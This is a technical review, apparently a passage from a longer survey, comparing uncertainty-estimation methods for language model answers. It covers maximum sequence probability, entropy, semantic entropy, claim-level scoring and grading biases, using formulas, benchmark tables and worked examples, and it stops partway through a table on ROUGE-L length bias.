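Rerunning a benchmark for every new method takes a lot of computation, especially when the methods score individual claims. In LM-Polygraph's biography test, the models write freely, so GPT-4 has to split each new set of texts into claims and judge them. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) instead provides a fixed set of 4,873 outputs in English, French, Spanish and German from four instruction-tuned open models. It includes 24 logits for each token, the raw numbers from which a model computes its token probabilities. Researchers can therefore test a new white-box score on the same text as earlier scores without running the models again.

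The saved numbers suit some methods better than others. CCP uses only the leading alternatives for each token, so 24 candidates should be plenty. Computing exact token entropy requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, probes require hidden states, and sampling-based methods require the model to generate more answers.

*MUCH* also emphasizes speed. Dentan and colleagues designed its method for splitting text into claims to be fast enough for monitoring a model while it writes, which would be difficult if each passage required a call to GPT-4. They found that current methods still have a lot of room to improve in both accuracy and computational efficiency.

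## Why a single sequence probability is hard to beat

In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, maximum sequence probability (MSP) did as well on question answering as methods that need several extra answers or a second model. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) offers a theoretical reason by showing that MSP and entropy both follow from one general definition of uncertainty and differ only in the penalty it uses.

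### Two penalties, two measures

A scoring rule $S$ compares a probability forecast with an outcome and returns a penalty. Here the forecast is the model's distribution over all possible answers, and the outcome is an answer $y'$ drawn from that same distribution. Uncertainty is the average penalty:

$$U(x)=\sum_{y'}P(y'\mid x)\,S(P,y').$$

The logarithmic score sets the penalty at $-\log P(y'\mid x)$, so an improbable answer costs more. Putting this into the sum gives the entropy over all answers:

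$$U_{\log}(x)=-\sum_{y'}P(y'\mid x)\log P(y'\mid x).$$

The zero-one score charges nothing if $y'$ is the model's most probable answer, $y^*$, and 1 if it is anything else. The sum then adds up the probability of every answer except $y^*$:

$$U_{0\text{-}1}(x)=\sum_{y'\neq y^*}P(y'\mid x)=1-P(y^*\mid x).$$

This is MSP. If three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 and the zero-one uncertainty is 0.40.

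The full derivation has a second term for uncertainty about the model's parameters. Estimating this term would require averaging over many alternative versions of the model, so both measures leave it out in practice.

Entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible answers, and the number of answers grows exponentially with length. Maximum sequence probability (MSP) is easier to estimate because it depends only on the most probable answer, which greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at every step) approximates. Greedy decoding can still miss that answer. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "A" and 0.9 after "B". Greedy decoding picks "A" and reaches a sequence probability of at most 0.30, while the best sequence starting with "B" has probability 0.36.

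Aichberger and colleagues also calculate how many random samples are enough to estimate each quantity. With probability $1-\delta$, the best sample comes within $\epsilon$ of the highest log-probability if

$$N\geq\frac{1}{P_\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $P_\epsilon$ is the total probability of all answers that close to the top. For entropy, the corresponding number is

$$N\geq\frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

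where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest log-probabilities. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, ten samples are enough for the maximum if the near-top answers hold 30% of the probability. Entropy needs 738 if the log-probabilities span ten nats.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the second bound covers the worst case and far fewer samples may be enough. The first bound also applies only to random samples, not to greedy decoding. The evidence for greedy decoding comes from a simulation with 2,000 artificial distributions over four-token sequences, which were small enough to compute the true values. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum, while entropy estimates still varied a lot after several samples.

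### The question or the answer

A single sequence probability ignores everything else the model might have said, as *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) points out. This is the usual argument for entropy, but whether the omission matters depends on what the score is used for.

Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two answers to one question. On another question, it gives one answer 0.6 and forty others 0.01 each. The entropies are 0.69 and 2.15, so the second question looks much riskier by entropy. But the user receives only one answer, with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If the model's probabilities match its chances of being right, the second answer is more likely to be correct.

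AUROC in these studies measures how well a score separates wrong answers from correct ones. This favours sequence probability, which describes the answer given, over entropy, which describes the model's uncertainty about the question as a whole. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) notes this distinction but, like most of the field, evaluates both kinds of score by the correctness of the main answer.

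### The experiments behind the theory

Aichberger and colleagues tested six open models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SVAMP (elementary arithmetic problems) and NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google). Each model answered once in short phrases and once in full sentences. The researchers graded the short answers by word overlap with the reference, and also used Llama 3.1 70B to judge both short and long answers.

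The likelihood score used only the greedy answer, while semantic entropy, sequence entropy and variants of both each used ten samples. Tuning the sampling temperature on separate questions gave these sampling methods a small advantage over the likelihood score.

Averaged over all settings, the likelihood of the single greedy answer had the highest AUROC, at 0.721, followed by discrete semantic entropy at 0.707, ordinary semantic entropy at 0.690 and sequence entropy at 0.677. Likelihood came first in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer length and grader, though its lead over the best sampling method was statistically significant in only five. When the system kept the 80% of answers with the lowest uncertainty, their accuracy was 72.9% with likelihood and 72.0% with the best alternative. These gains are small, but likelihood is simpler, so it would be preferable even if it only matched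 the other methods.

However, on the instruction-tuned 70B model, the one most like a deployed assistant, likelihood was outscored in all three settings, by about 0.01 on short answers and 0.04 on full sentences. Likelihood also did worse on full sentences in general, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.77 on short phrases.

The choice of likelihood score matters too. Dividing by length lowered AUROC in all 18 settings, in one case from 0.649 to 0.532. Aichberger and colleagues suggest that averaging hides the few improbable tokens that indicate a likely error. Perplexity also averages over length, so a paper that uses it as the only likelihood baseline may be using a weak one. Aichberger and colleagues list Kuhn and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues, and Nikitin and colleagues among those that left out single-answer scores altogether, so the results in those papers can't show whether semantic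 entropy beats MSP.

### One meaning, several phrasings

The main objection to MSP is that it measures uncertainty about a string of words, so it can't separate variation in wording from uncertainty about meaning. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) raises this objection to sequence likelihood in a study of audio models.

For one question, a model might assign probability 0.30 to each of three phrasings of the same answer and 0.10 to a different answer. The shared answer then has a total probability of 0.90, but no single string has more than 0.30. For a second question, the model might assign 0.55 and 0.45 to two different answers, each with a single phrasing. The table gives the uncertainty under four measures.

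| Measure | Three phrasings of one answer | Two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (zero-one score over strings) | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Sequence entropy (logarithmic score over strings) | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy (logarithmic score over meanings) | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Zero-one score over meanings | 0.10 | 0.45 |

MSP and sequence entropy both rank the two questions in the wrong order, so the error comes from counting strings rather than from the zero-one penalty. The measure in the last row, which Aichberger and colleagues call maximum cluster probability, applies that penalty to meanings instead. It looks like the best of the four because it handles paraphrase and still describes the top answer. However, estimating it requires several samples, so it loses MSP's computational advantage, and they leave testing it to future work.

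Semantic entropy can be inaccurate when estimated from few samples. In the second question, two random samples agree with probability $0.55^2+0.45^2=0.505$, so a two-sample estimate based on the share of answers in each cluster would show no uncertainty about half the time. The chance of this falls to 7% with five samples and 0.3% with ten. Experiments are needed to determine whether this random error does more damage than the systematic error MSP makes where paraphrases are common.

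Short answers leave little room for paraphrase, which probably helps explain why MSP does well on trivia.

### Likelihood against semantic entropy

*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) compared the two scores on the same greedy answers from two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ), the source of NQ-Open. Semantic entropy was computed from ten samples at temperature 1.

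| Model and dataset | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, semantic entropy | ECE, likelihood | ECE, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.505 | 0.542 | 0.045 | 0.213 |
| Llama, NQ | 0.514 | 0.577 | 0.197 | 0.028 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.621 | 0.559 | 0.044 | 0.025 |
| Mistral, NQ | 0.633 | 0.510 | 0.328 | 0.023 |

Semantic entropy ranked answers better than likelihood with Llama but worse with Mistral. It was far better calibrated on NQ, but much worse on TriviaQA with Llama. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that no family of methods is best at both ranking and calibration. On NQ with Mistral, likelihood is better for deciding which answers to withhold, while semantic entropy is better for showing users a confidence percentage.

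I would not put much weight on the ranking half of this test.

With Llama on TriviaQA, likelihood was barely better than guessing, whereas Aichberger and colleagues got an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.81 from the same model and dataset with short answers. Different prompts or grading could explain the gap. Abbasli and colleagues also rescaled semantic entropy. They divided it by $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of meanings found, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a confidence. Two equally weighted meanings and ten equally weighted meanings therefore both get a confidence of zero, whereas plain semantic entropy is 0.69 for two and 2.30 for ten.

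Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger test while developing a method called PRO, which uses only sequence probabilities. PRO generates ten answers, discards those with a probability below a threshold $\alpha$, and computes from the remaining $K$

$$U_{\text{PRO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\ln\frac{1}{p_i}+\Bigl(1-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\Bigr)\ln\frac{1}{p_K},$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are their probabilities in descending order. The second term stands for all the answers outside this set. Each of them has a probability of at most $p_K$, so its surprise is at least $\ln(1/p_K)$. That makes the formula a lower bound on the entropy. With $K=1$ it reduces to the negative log-probability of the top answer, which ranks answers exactly as MSP does.

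Across five open models and three question datasets, PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739. The probability of the single most likely answer had 0.715, its length-averaged version 0.646, and semantic entropy 0.618. Without length averaging, the probability of the most likely answer beat semantic entropy in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. But the samples for semantic entropy came from diverse beam search, which favors answers that differ from each other. The method assumes random sampling, so this may have lowered its score considerably.

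About two-thirds of PRO's average advantage over plain likelihood comes from one model, Llama 2 13B, on two datasets. On the other four models, the gain averages 0.01. PRO also needs ten generated answers and a threshold tuned on 100 graded questions per model and dataset.

PRO also reflects agreement between answers. In one example, the ten answers to a question about the sixth US president include "John Quincy Adams" three times, each with probability 0.455. PRO counts all three and gives an uncertainty of 0.40, whereas counting the string once would give 1.36.

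### Methods that beat likelihood

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer improvement over baselines that include raw sequence probability and perplexity. The method groups the greedy answer and a few samples by meaning, turns the groups into a multiple-choice question with an added "None of the above" option, and gives the question to the same model. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the letter that stands for the greedy answer.

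If a model answers "Canberra" and the samples are "It is Canberra" and "Sydney", the options are "Canberra", "Sydney" and "none of the above". The method merges paraphrases, as semantic entropy does, but still scores the answer the user receives. It also uses the model's evaluation of the alternatives, which neither entropy nor MSP does.

Cao and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and used GPT-4.1 as the grader. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over the seven models.

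| Method | Extra answers | TriviaQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0 | 0.884 | 0.756 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.887 | 0.735 |
| Semantic entropy | 2 | 0.784 | 0.730 |
| Semantic entropy | 8 | 0.835 | 0.775 |
| Semantic entropy | 16 | 0.862 | 0.786 |
| Clustered Self-Assessment | 2 | 0.924 | 0.837 |
| Clustered Self-Assessment | 8 | 0.932 | 0.841 |
| Clustered Self-Assessment | 16 | 0.934 | 0.843 |

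Clustered Self-Assessment beat both likelihood baselines on every model, even with only two extra answers. Semantic entropy lost to sequence probability on all seven models on TriviaQA, even with 16 samples. On NQ, with eight or 16 samples, it beat sequence probability on the five Qwen models but lost on the two Gemma models.

The gain depends on clustering. When Cao and colleagues listed the raw samples as separate options, average AUROC fell to 0.895 on TriviaQA and 0.761 on NQ, hardly better than sequence probability. This is good evidence that paraphrases are a problem because they split the model's probability among several versions of one answer. Removing the samples leaves a form of P(True), which averaged 0.840 and 0.728, worse than sequence probability on both datasets.

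Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, estimate semantic entropy better from few samples. Their Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible distributions over meanings and updates it with each sample. It also uses the sequence probabilities, because a meaning must be at least as probable as all the distinct strings seen so far that express it, combined. A single string with a probability near 1 is therefore enough to show that the entropy is near zero.

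The comparison covered 12 settings, pairing three instruction-tuned models with four question datasets. With two samples, the Bayesian estimate beat sequence likelihood in 11 of the 12, with an average AUROC of 0.749 against 0.637. With five samples, it did so in all 12 and averaged 0.781. Even ordinary discrete semantic entropy beat sequence likelihood in all 12 with five samples, averaging 0.765.

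This contradicts the results of Aichberger and colleagues, and the difference in likelihood baselines explains only part of the disagreement. Ciosek and colleagues scored an answer sampled at temperature 0.1 instead of a greedy one. At that temperature, a model choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 still picks the more likely one 88% of the time, so most answers should be close to greedy. The models and prompts probably matter more. Ciosek and colleagues used three instruction-tuned models and followed the protocol of Farquhar and colleagues, who asked for complete sentences. Aichberger and colleagues also found that likelihood was weak on full sentences.

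A method can address both objections and still do no better than plain likelihood. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that semantic density scores the greedy answer by how close it is in meaning to the sampled answers, without sorting answers into hard clusters. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, semantic density averaged 0.709, just below the 0.715 of plain likelihood.

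### What the extra generations buy

MSP takes almost no computation beyond generating the answer, while ten-sample semantic entropy takes ten more generations and the comparisons between them. Running the samples in parallel saves time but not much computation.

Cao and colleagues score the same answers with every method, so their results allow the cleanest comparison of gain with computation. On NQ, semantic entropy used 16 extra answers to improve AUROC over sequence probability by 0.030, or about 0.002 per extra answer. Clustered Self-Assessment improved it by 0.081 with two extra answers, and the next 14 added only 0.006. Given one right and one wrong answer on NQ, sequence probability ranks the wrong one higher about 24% of the time, compared with about 16% for Clustered Self-Assessment with two extra answers. That is a third fewer mistakes for roughly three times the generation compute,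 plus the clustering and one short pass for the multiple-choice question.

Varying the number of samples per answer can reduce the total. Ciosek and colleagues stopped sampling once their entropy estimate was certain enough, and matched the AUROC of standard semantic entropy with 59% of the usual number of samples. Abbasli and colleagues suggest sending only low-confidence answers to a check that takes more computation. Using MSP to select one answer in five for a two-sample check would add an average of 0.4 generations per answer, but wrong answers to which the model had given a high probability would go unchecked.

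## How results change with task and answer length

Most of the evidence for sequence probability comes from questions that a model can answer in a few words. To test longer outputs, Vashurin and colleagues pooled their two base models' outputs on all seven standard datasets and sorted them by length into groups of roughly equal size. The table gives the PRR of several scores in each group. The degree-matrix score here measures similarity by how strongly one sample implies another.

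| Output length in characters | MSP | Perplexity | CCP | Semantic entropy | SAR | Degree matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
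| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

MSP leads the degree-matrix score by 0.07 on the shortest outputs and trails it by 0.37 on the longest. The degree-matrix score moves ahead at 7 to 24 characters, about the length of a person's name.

Sampling-based scores can still get worse as answers get longer. A version of the degree matrix that treats two samples as similar unless they contradict each other falls to 0.20 in the longest group. Two long texts can make different claims without contradicting each other, so this version probably misses much of the disagreement between samples.

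### Why long texts weaken token probabilities

A token probability reflects uncertainty about both wording and content, and a long text gives the model many more choices of wording.

Suppose a model writes a paragraph with ten places where two phrasings are equally good. Even if it is sure of every fact, the paragraph's probability is at most $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Each choice adds $\ln 2=0.69$ to the negative log-probability. If the model gives one fact a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.95, that adds $\ln(0.95/0.5)=0.64$, slightly less than one more harmless choice of wording would. MSP therefore can't distinguish doubt about a fact from an extra choice of wording.

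Perplexity doesn't solve this, because it averages the doubtful fact's effect over every token. In a 100-token paragraph, the extra 0.64 raises the average by only 0.0064. A method that compares samples by meaning can ignore most of the rewording if its similarity model works on texts of that length.

### Length and task are mixed together

The length table overstates how well these scores work on long texts, because each length group can contain outputs from several tasks. The shortest outputs are presumably mostly multiple-choice letters, while the longer groups mix worked arithmetic, translations and summaries.

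The translations scored much higher than the summaries on AlignScore, an automatic grader that checks whether two texts agree in content. Translations averaged 0.81 to 0.85 out of 1, while summaries averaged 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral. An uncertainty score can therefore do well on the pooled data just by assigning higher uncertainty to summaries than to translations.

This effect can be large. Suppose half of the outputs are summaries with a quality of 0.05 each, and the other half are translations, of which 85% have a quality of 1 and 15% have a quality of 0. A score that ranks every summary as more uncertain than every translation, but orders the translations at random, has a PRR of 0.79 even though it doesn't separate good translations from bad ones.

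Something similar probably happened in the real data. The degree-matrix score has a PRR of 0.78 for outputs of 139 to 210 characters, but it never exceeds 0.41 on arithmetic, translation or summarization when Vashurin and colleagues test each dataset separately, which is better evidence. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for Stable LM 2 12B and the second is for Mistral 7B. The translation rows use COMET, an automatic grader of translation quality, and the summarization row uses AlignScore.

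| Task (dataset) | MSP | CCP | Semantic entropy | SAR | Degree matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.41 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.37 / 0.35 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.67 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.27 / 0.34 |
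| French to English | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.29 / 0.22 |
| German to English | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.41 / 0.34 |
| Summarization (XSum) | −0.09 / 0.06 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.30 |

### Multiple choice

Scores based on token probabilities perform best on multiple-choice questions. The answer is a letter, so there is nothing to paraphrase, and sampling would only coarsely estimate the probability that the model already gives for that letter. If the chosen letter has a probability of 0.90 on one question and 0.99 on another, ten samples will all agree 35% of the time on the first and 90% of the time on the second. When they all agree on both questions, the agreement score is the same for both, while MSP still differs.

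Differences in output length may also explain MSP's lead on Stable LM. MSP scores 0.52 there and perplexity scores 0.41, although the two methods rank answers identically when every answer has the same number of tokens. The outputs must therefore have varied in length, and MSP may have gained by penalizing those that continued after the answer letter. On Mistral, both methods score 0.47.

Sampling also does relatively poorly on multiple choice when the method can use only the model's text output. With GPT-4o-mini, the best verbalized-confidence prompt reached a PRR of 0.44 on MMLU, compared with 0.32 for the best sampling-based score. With the instruction-tuned Mistral the figures were 0.34 and 0.27, and with the chat version of Stable LM the two approaches tied at 0.23. On trivia, the best sampling-based score beat the best verbalized one on all three models.

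### Short factual answers

On trivia and on questions about a conversation, the degree-matrix score is the best or within rounding error of the best on both base models. It beats MSP by 0.02 to 0.09. These answers average about four tokens, which allows only a few phrasings of the same fact, so one would expect comparing meanings to help modestly.

Semantic entropy also compares meanings, but it does worse than MSP on both datasets with both models. The gain therefore depends on how a method uses the samples, and semantic entropy may do worse because it groups them into hard clusters.

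In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, MSP clearly won on one of the four smaller models, so this result may not hold for trivia in general.

### Arithmetic

No single family of methods leads on arithmetic in LM-Polygraph. HUQ-MD, a hybrid of a likelihood score and Mahalanobis distance, scores best on Stable LM at 0.50, and CCP scores best on Mistral at 0.53. MSP trails HUQ-MD by 0.15 on Stable LM and CCP by 0.06 on Mistral.

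The degree matrix is strong on trivia but weak on GSM8K. The reference solutions in GSM8K average 129 tokens, and a language-inference model may struggle to compare worked solutions, which can share most of their steps but end in different numbers. The results partly support this explanation. When the degree matrix uses plain word overlap instead of language inference, its PRR on GSM8K rises from 0.27 to 0.36 on Stable LM and from 0.34 to 0.42 on Mistral. The eigenvalue score also improves with this change, but eccentricity gets worse.

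On arithmetic problems, Mahalanobis distance has a PRR of 0.29 with Stable LM and 0.38 with Mistral, but its PRR is below zero on the other three question datasets. Perhaps unusual-looking arithmetic problems are also harder, whereas a trivia question can look ordinary and still require an obscure fact.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* concludes from low answer-only scores on two metrics that uncertainty is harder to measure in mathematics. These scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, because both metrics fall when accuracy falls and the small models got very few of these problems right.

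The results are more informative when the models reason first. Qwen3-1.7B then gets about 70% of the problems right, estimated from the accuracy-rejection area of a score that ranks answers at random. The degree-matrix score reaches an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy, 0.71 for MSP and 0.64 for perplexity. BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's own judgment, reaches 0.93. Agreement is therefore a good sign of correct arithmetic for at least one model, although similar scores did poorly in LM-Polygraph. The studies used different models and prompts, so the task alone can't explain the difference.

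MSP is also poorly calibrated on answers that include reasoning. It multiplies several hundred token probabilities, so nearly every answer gets a confidence close to zero, whether or not the final number is right. Its ECE is therefore almost equal to the model's accuracy, at 0.69. Perplexity, converted to a confidence, has an ECE of only 0.05 on these answers, although it ranks them slightly worse than MSP does.

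### Translation and summarization

In translation, the best method depends on the metric used to grade the output. With COMET, SAR is best or tied for best on Stable LM, and mean token entropy is best on Mistral, at 0.42 for French and 0.51 for German. With AlignScore, methods that compare samples using natural language inference perform best. One of these, the degree matrix, scores 0.21 to 0.31 across the two models and language pairs, while MSP scores 0.08 to 0.12.

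One plausible reason is that translation quality depends partly on wording. The source text fixes most of the content, so the model's uncertainty is often about phrasing. Token probabilities reflect that uncertainty, which helps predict quality scores that penalize poor wording. They are less useful when grading checks only whether the content matches.

Sampling-based methods have their clearest advantage on summarization. Semantic entropy and the degree matrix have PRRs of about 0.30 on both models, while MSP's is close to zero. Mean token entropy is much worse than chance, at −0.41 on Stable LM and −0.33 on Mistral, so the summaries with the most confident token predictions tended to be the worst. A base model that copies or repeats text would produce this pattern, since repetition is easy to predict.

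However, almost every summary was poor, with average AlignScores of 0.03 and 0.07, so the test mainly measures how well an uncertainty score identifies the few acceptable ones. With a system that summarizes well, the score would instead need to identify the few poor summaries, and the methods might rank differently.

### Code

LM-Polygraph has no programming task, so the evidence on code comes from the 164 HumanEval problems in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. The table shows AUROC when the models write their programs without reasoning first. Most error margins are between 0.04 and 0.05.

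| Model | MSP | Degree matrix | P(True) | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | 0.41 | not tested | 0.45 |

Methods that ask the model to judge its own program do best on the Qwen models, while methods that measure agreement between samples do best on the Llama models. MSP and the degree matrix differ by more than their error margins only on Llama-3.2-3B, and both perform close to chance on the Qwen models.

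Comparing programs as text can make a reliable model look uncertain, because two programs can look completely different and compute the same thing. The similarity measure can also miss a bug when programs that differ by one character behave differently. A model that can read code may detect what the text comparison misses, which would explain the good results for self-judgment on Qwen, but the Llama results show that not every model can do this.

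Prompting the four small models to reason before answering raised the average of the three ranking metrics by about 5% on trivia and 33% on arithmetic, but lowered it by 2% on code. The arithmetic gain is inflated because two of the three metrics rise with the model's accuracy. The drop on code may be noise, since it is small and the test had only 164 problems.

### Scoring the claims in a long text

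A single score for a long text is of limited use even when it ranks texts well. A biography may contain thirty correct facts and two false ones, and a reader needs to know which two. Claim-level methods therefore split the text into short factual statements, match each one to the tokens that express it, and score only those tokens. For MSP, the uncertainty of a claim with token positions $C$ is

$$U(C)=1-\prod_{l\in C}P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x).$$

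Suppose a model writes "She was born in Vienna in 1890", giving "born" a probability of 0.9, "Vienna" 0.3 and "1890" 0.6. Ignoring the other words, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.16. It makes one claim about the place and another about the year, and both use the word "born". The claim about the place has an uncertainty of $1-0.9\times0.3=0.73$, which is higher than the $1-0.9\times0.6=0.46$ for the claim about the year.

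This works only as well as the probabilities, and each probability depends on the text before it. If Vienna is wrong and the model then calls the woman Austrian, "Austrian" may get a high probability because it fits the earlier mistake. Vashurin and colleagues mention the risk that an early false claim can lead to further ones.

Models wrote biographies of up to 256 tokens for about 100 people in each of the four languages. The people were chosen from GPT-4's list of the most famous people since 1900. Mistral's English biographies contained 2,499 claims, of which 20.5% were false or unsupported. On these claims, CCP also had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than MSP, a measure that is high when the claims flagged first are mostly false. CCP scored 0.46 and MSP scored 0.33, while random flagging would score about 0.21.

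Most comparisons between languages in this test also involve different models. The exception is Jais 13B, an Arabic-English model that wrote biographies in both languages. With Jais, CCP's AUROC was only 0.03 higher than MSP's in English (0.68 against 0.65) but 0.13 higher in Arabic. The English result for Jais also shows that the gap of 0.09 with Mistral isn't typical even of English.

GPT-4 could not match roughly 5% of claims to tokens, so these claims were dropped. They may not be a random sample, and a deployed system would need another way to handle them.

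### Turning claims into questions

Sampling-based methods can't use this token matching, so Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, turn claims back into short questions.

Their study applies 19 methods to Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Seven use token probabilities, three use the model's internal states, seven compare several outputs, and two ask the model to judge its answer. The three that use internal states can run only on Llama. Two of the 19 learn from labelled answers. The study also covers long texts, changes of threshold and prompt, and combinations of scores. The 19 methods include a length-averaged likelihood, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity, but they don't include MSP or CCP.

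For the long-form experiment, Bakman and colleagues took 50 requests for biographies and 50 questions from LongFact-Objects, a dataset covering 38 topics from chemistry to gaming. GPT-4o-mini split each response into claims, then split those claims again because the first pass often left two facts in one sentence. This produced between 1,049 and 1,780 claims for each combination of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each claim by checking it against Google Search results.

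The researchers tried three ways of applying a short-answer method to a claim:

- The naive approach keeps the original request, such as "Tell me a bio of Andrew Shue", and treats the claim as the response.
- Question generation has the model write a question that the claim would answer, then scores the claim as the answer to it.
- Question-answer generation also writes a question, but has the model answer it afresh. If the new answer means the same as the claim, the method scores the new answer. If not, the claim gets a very high uncertainty.

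Question-answer generation generally worked best and the naive approach worst. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the results improved both question-based approaches, with few exceptions.

For example, Llama-3-8B wrote in the study that Andrew Shue played Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club*, but the actor was Emilio Estevez. Suppose the model is then asked "Who played Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club*?" and answers "Emilio Estevez" every time. Under plain question generation, semantic entropy would be zero and the false claim would look safe, because the method measures uncertainty about the question regardless of which answer is under test. Question-answer generation would mark the claim as risky because the new answer doesn't match it.

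The result depends heavily on the question, though. "What role did Andrew Shue play in *The Breakfast Club*?" takes the error for granted. The model may well reply "Andrew Clark", which matches the claim. Suppose that four of five samples repeat this and one says that Shue wasn't in the film. With a similarity of 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the degree-matrix score is

$$1-\frac{4+4+4+4+1}{25}=0.32.$$

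If a mismatch counts as 1, averaging the scores for this question and the better one gives $(1+0.32)/2=0.66$. Asking several questions therefore gives a false claim more chances to fail, but it may still pass if they all repeat the false premise. One example in the study's prompt turns a claim about the Great Depression into a yes-or-no question that restates it.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with the uncertainty method, because with five questions, the number of fresh answers that match the claim already measures consistency. Testing that number alone would show how much the 19 methods add.

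Even with these adaptations, PRR was noticeably lower for long answers than for short questions such as those in TriviaQA. It was also lower on LongFact-Objects, which covers a broad range of topics, than on biographies.

The approach takes more than 1,200 short generations per biography, not counting the comparisons of meaning. Llama's biographies contained about 35 claims each, and every claim needs five questions, each with a fresh answer and five samples. CCP needs no extra generations, but Bakman and colleagues didn't include it, so their results can't show whether the extra computation finds more false claims than CCP would.

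## How grading choices change the ranking

The comparisons so far used word overlap, trained metrics such as AlignScore, or a large model as judge to grade answers. These correctness functions often grade the same answer differently, and switching between them can change the ranking of the uncertainty methods even when the answers and uncertainty scores stay the same.

Some grading errors do little harm. In an analysis of such errors, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that mistakes unrelated to the uncertainty score pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to

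$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(a+b-1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 are measured as 0.74 and 0.66. The gap shrinks, but with enough answers the better method still ranks higher. The order can change when the grader's mistakes depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score, such as answer length.

### How length bias works

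ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap metric, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$, the usual F1 version of the score is $2\ell/(n+m)$, so every extra word in the answer lowers it.

Consider four answers about capital cities, each graded against a one-word reference.

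| Answer | Reference | Words in answer | Really correct? | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Toronto | Ottawa | 1 | No | 0 |
| The capital of Peru is Lima | Lima | 6 | Yes | 0.29 |
| The capital of Turkey is Istanbul | Ankara | 6 | No | 0 |

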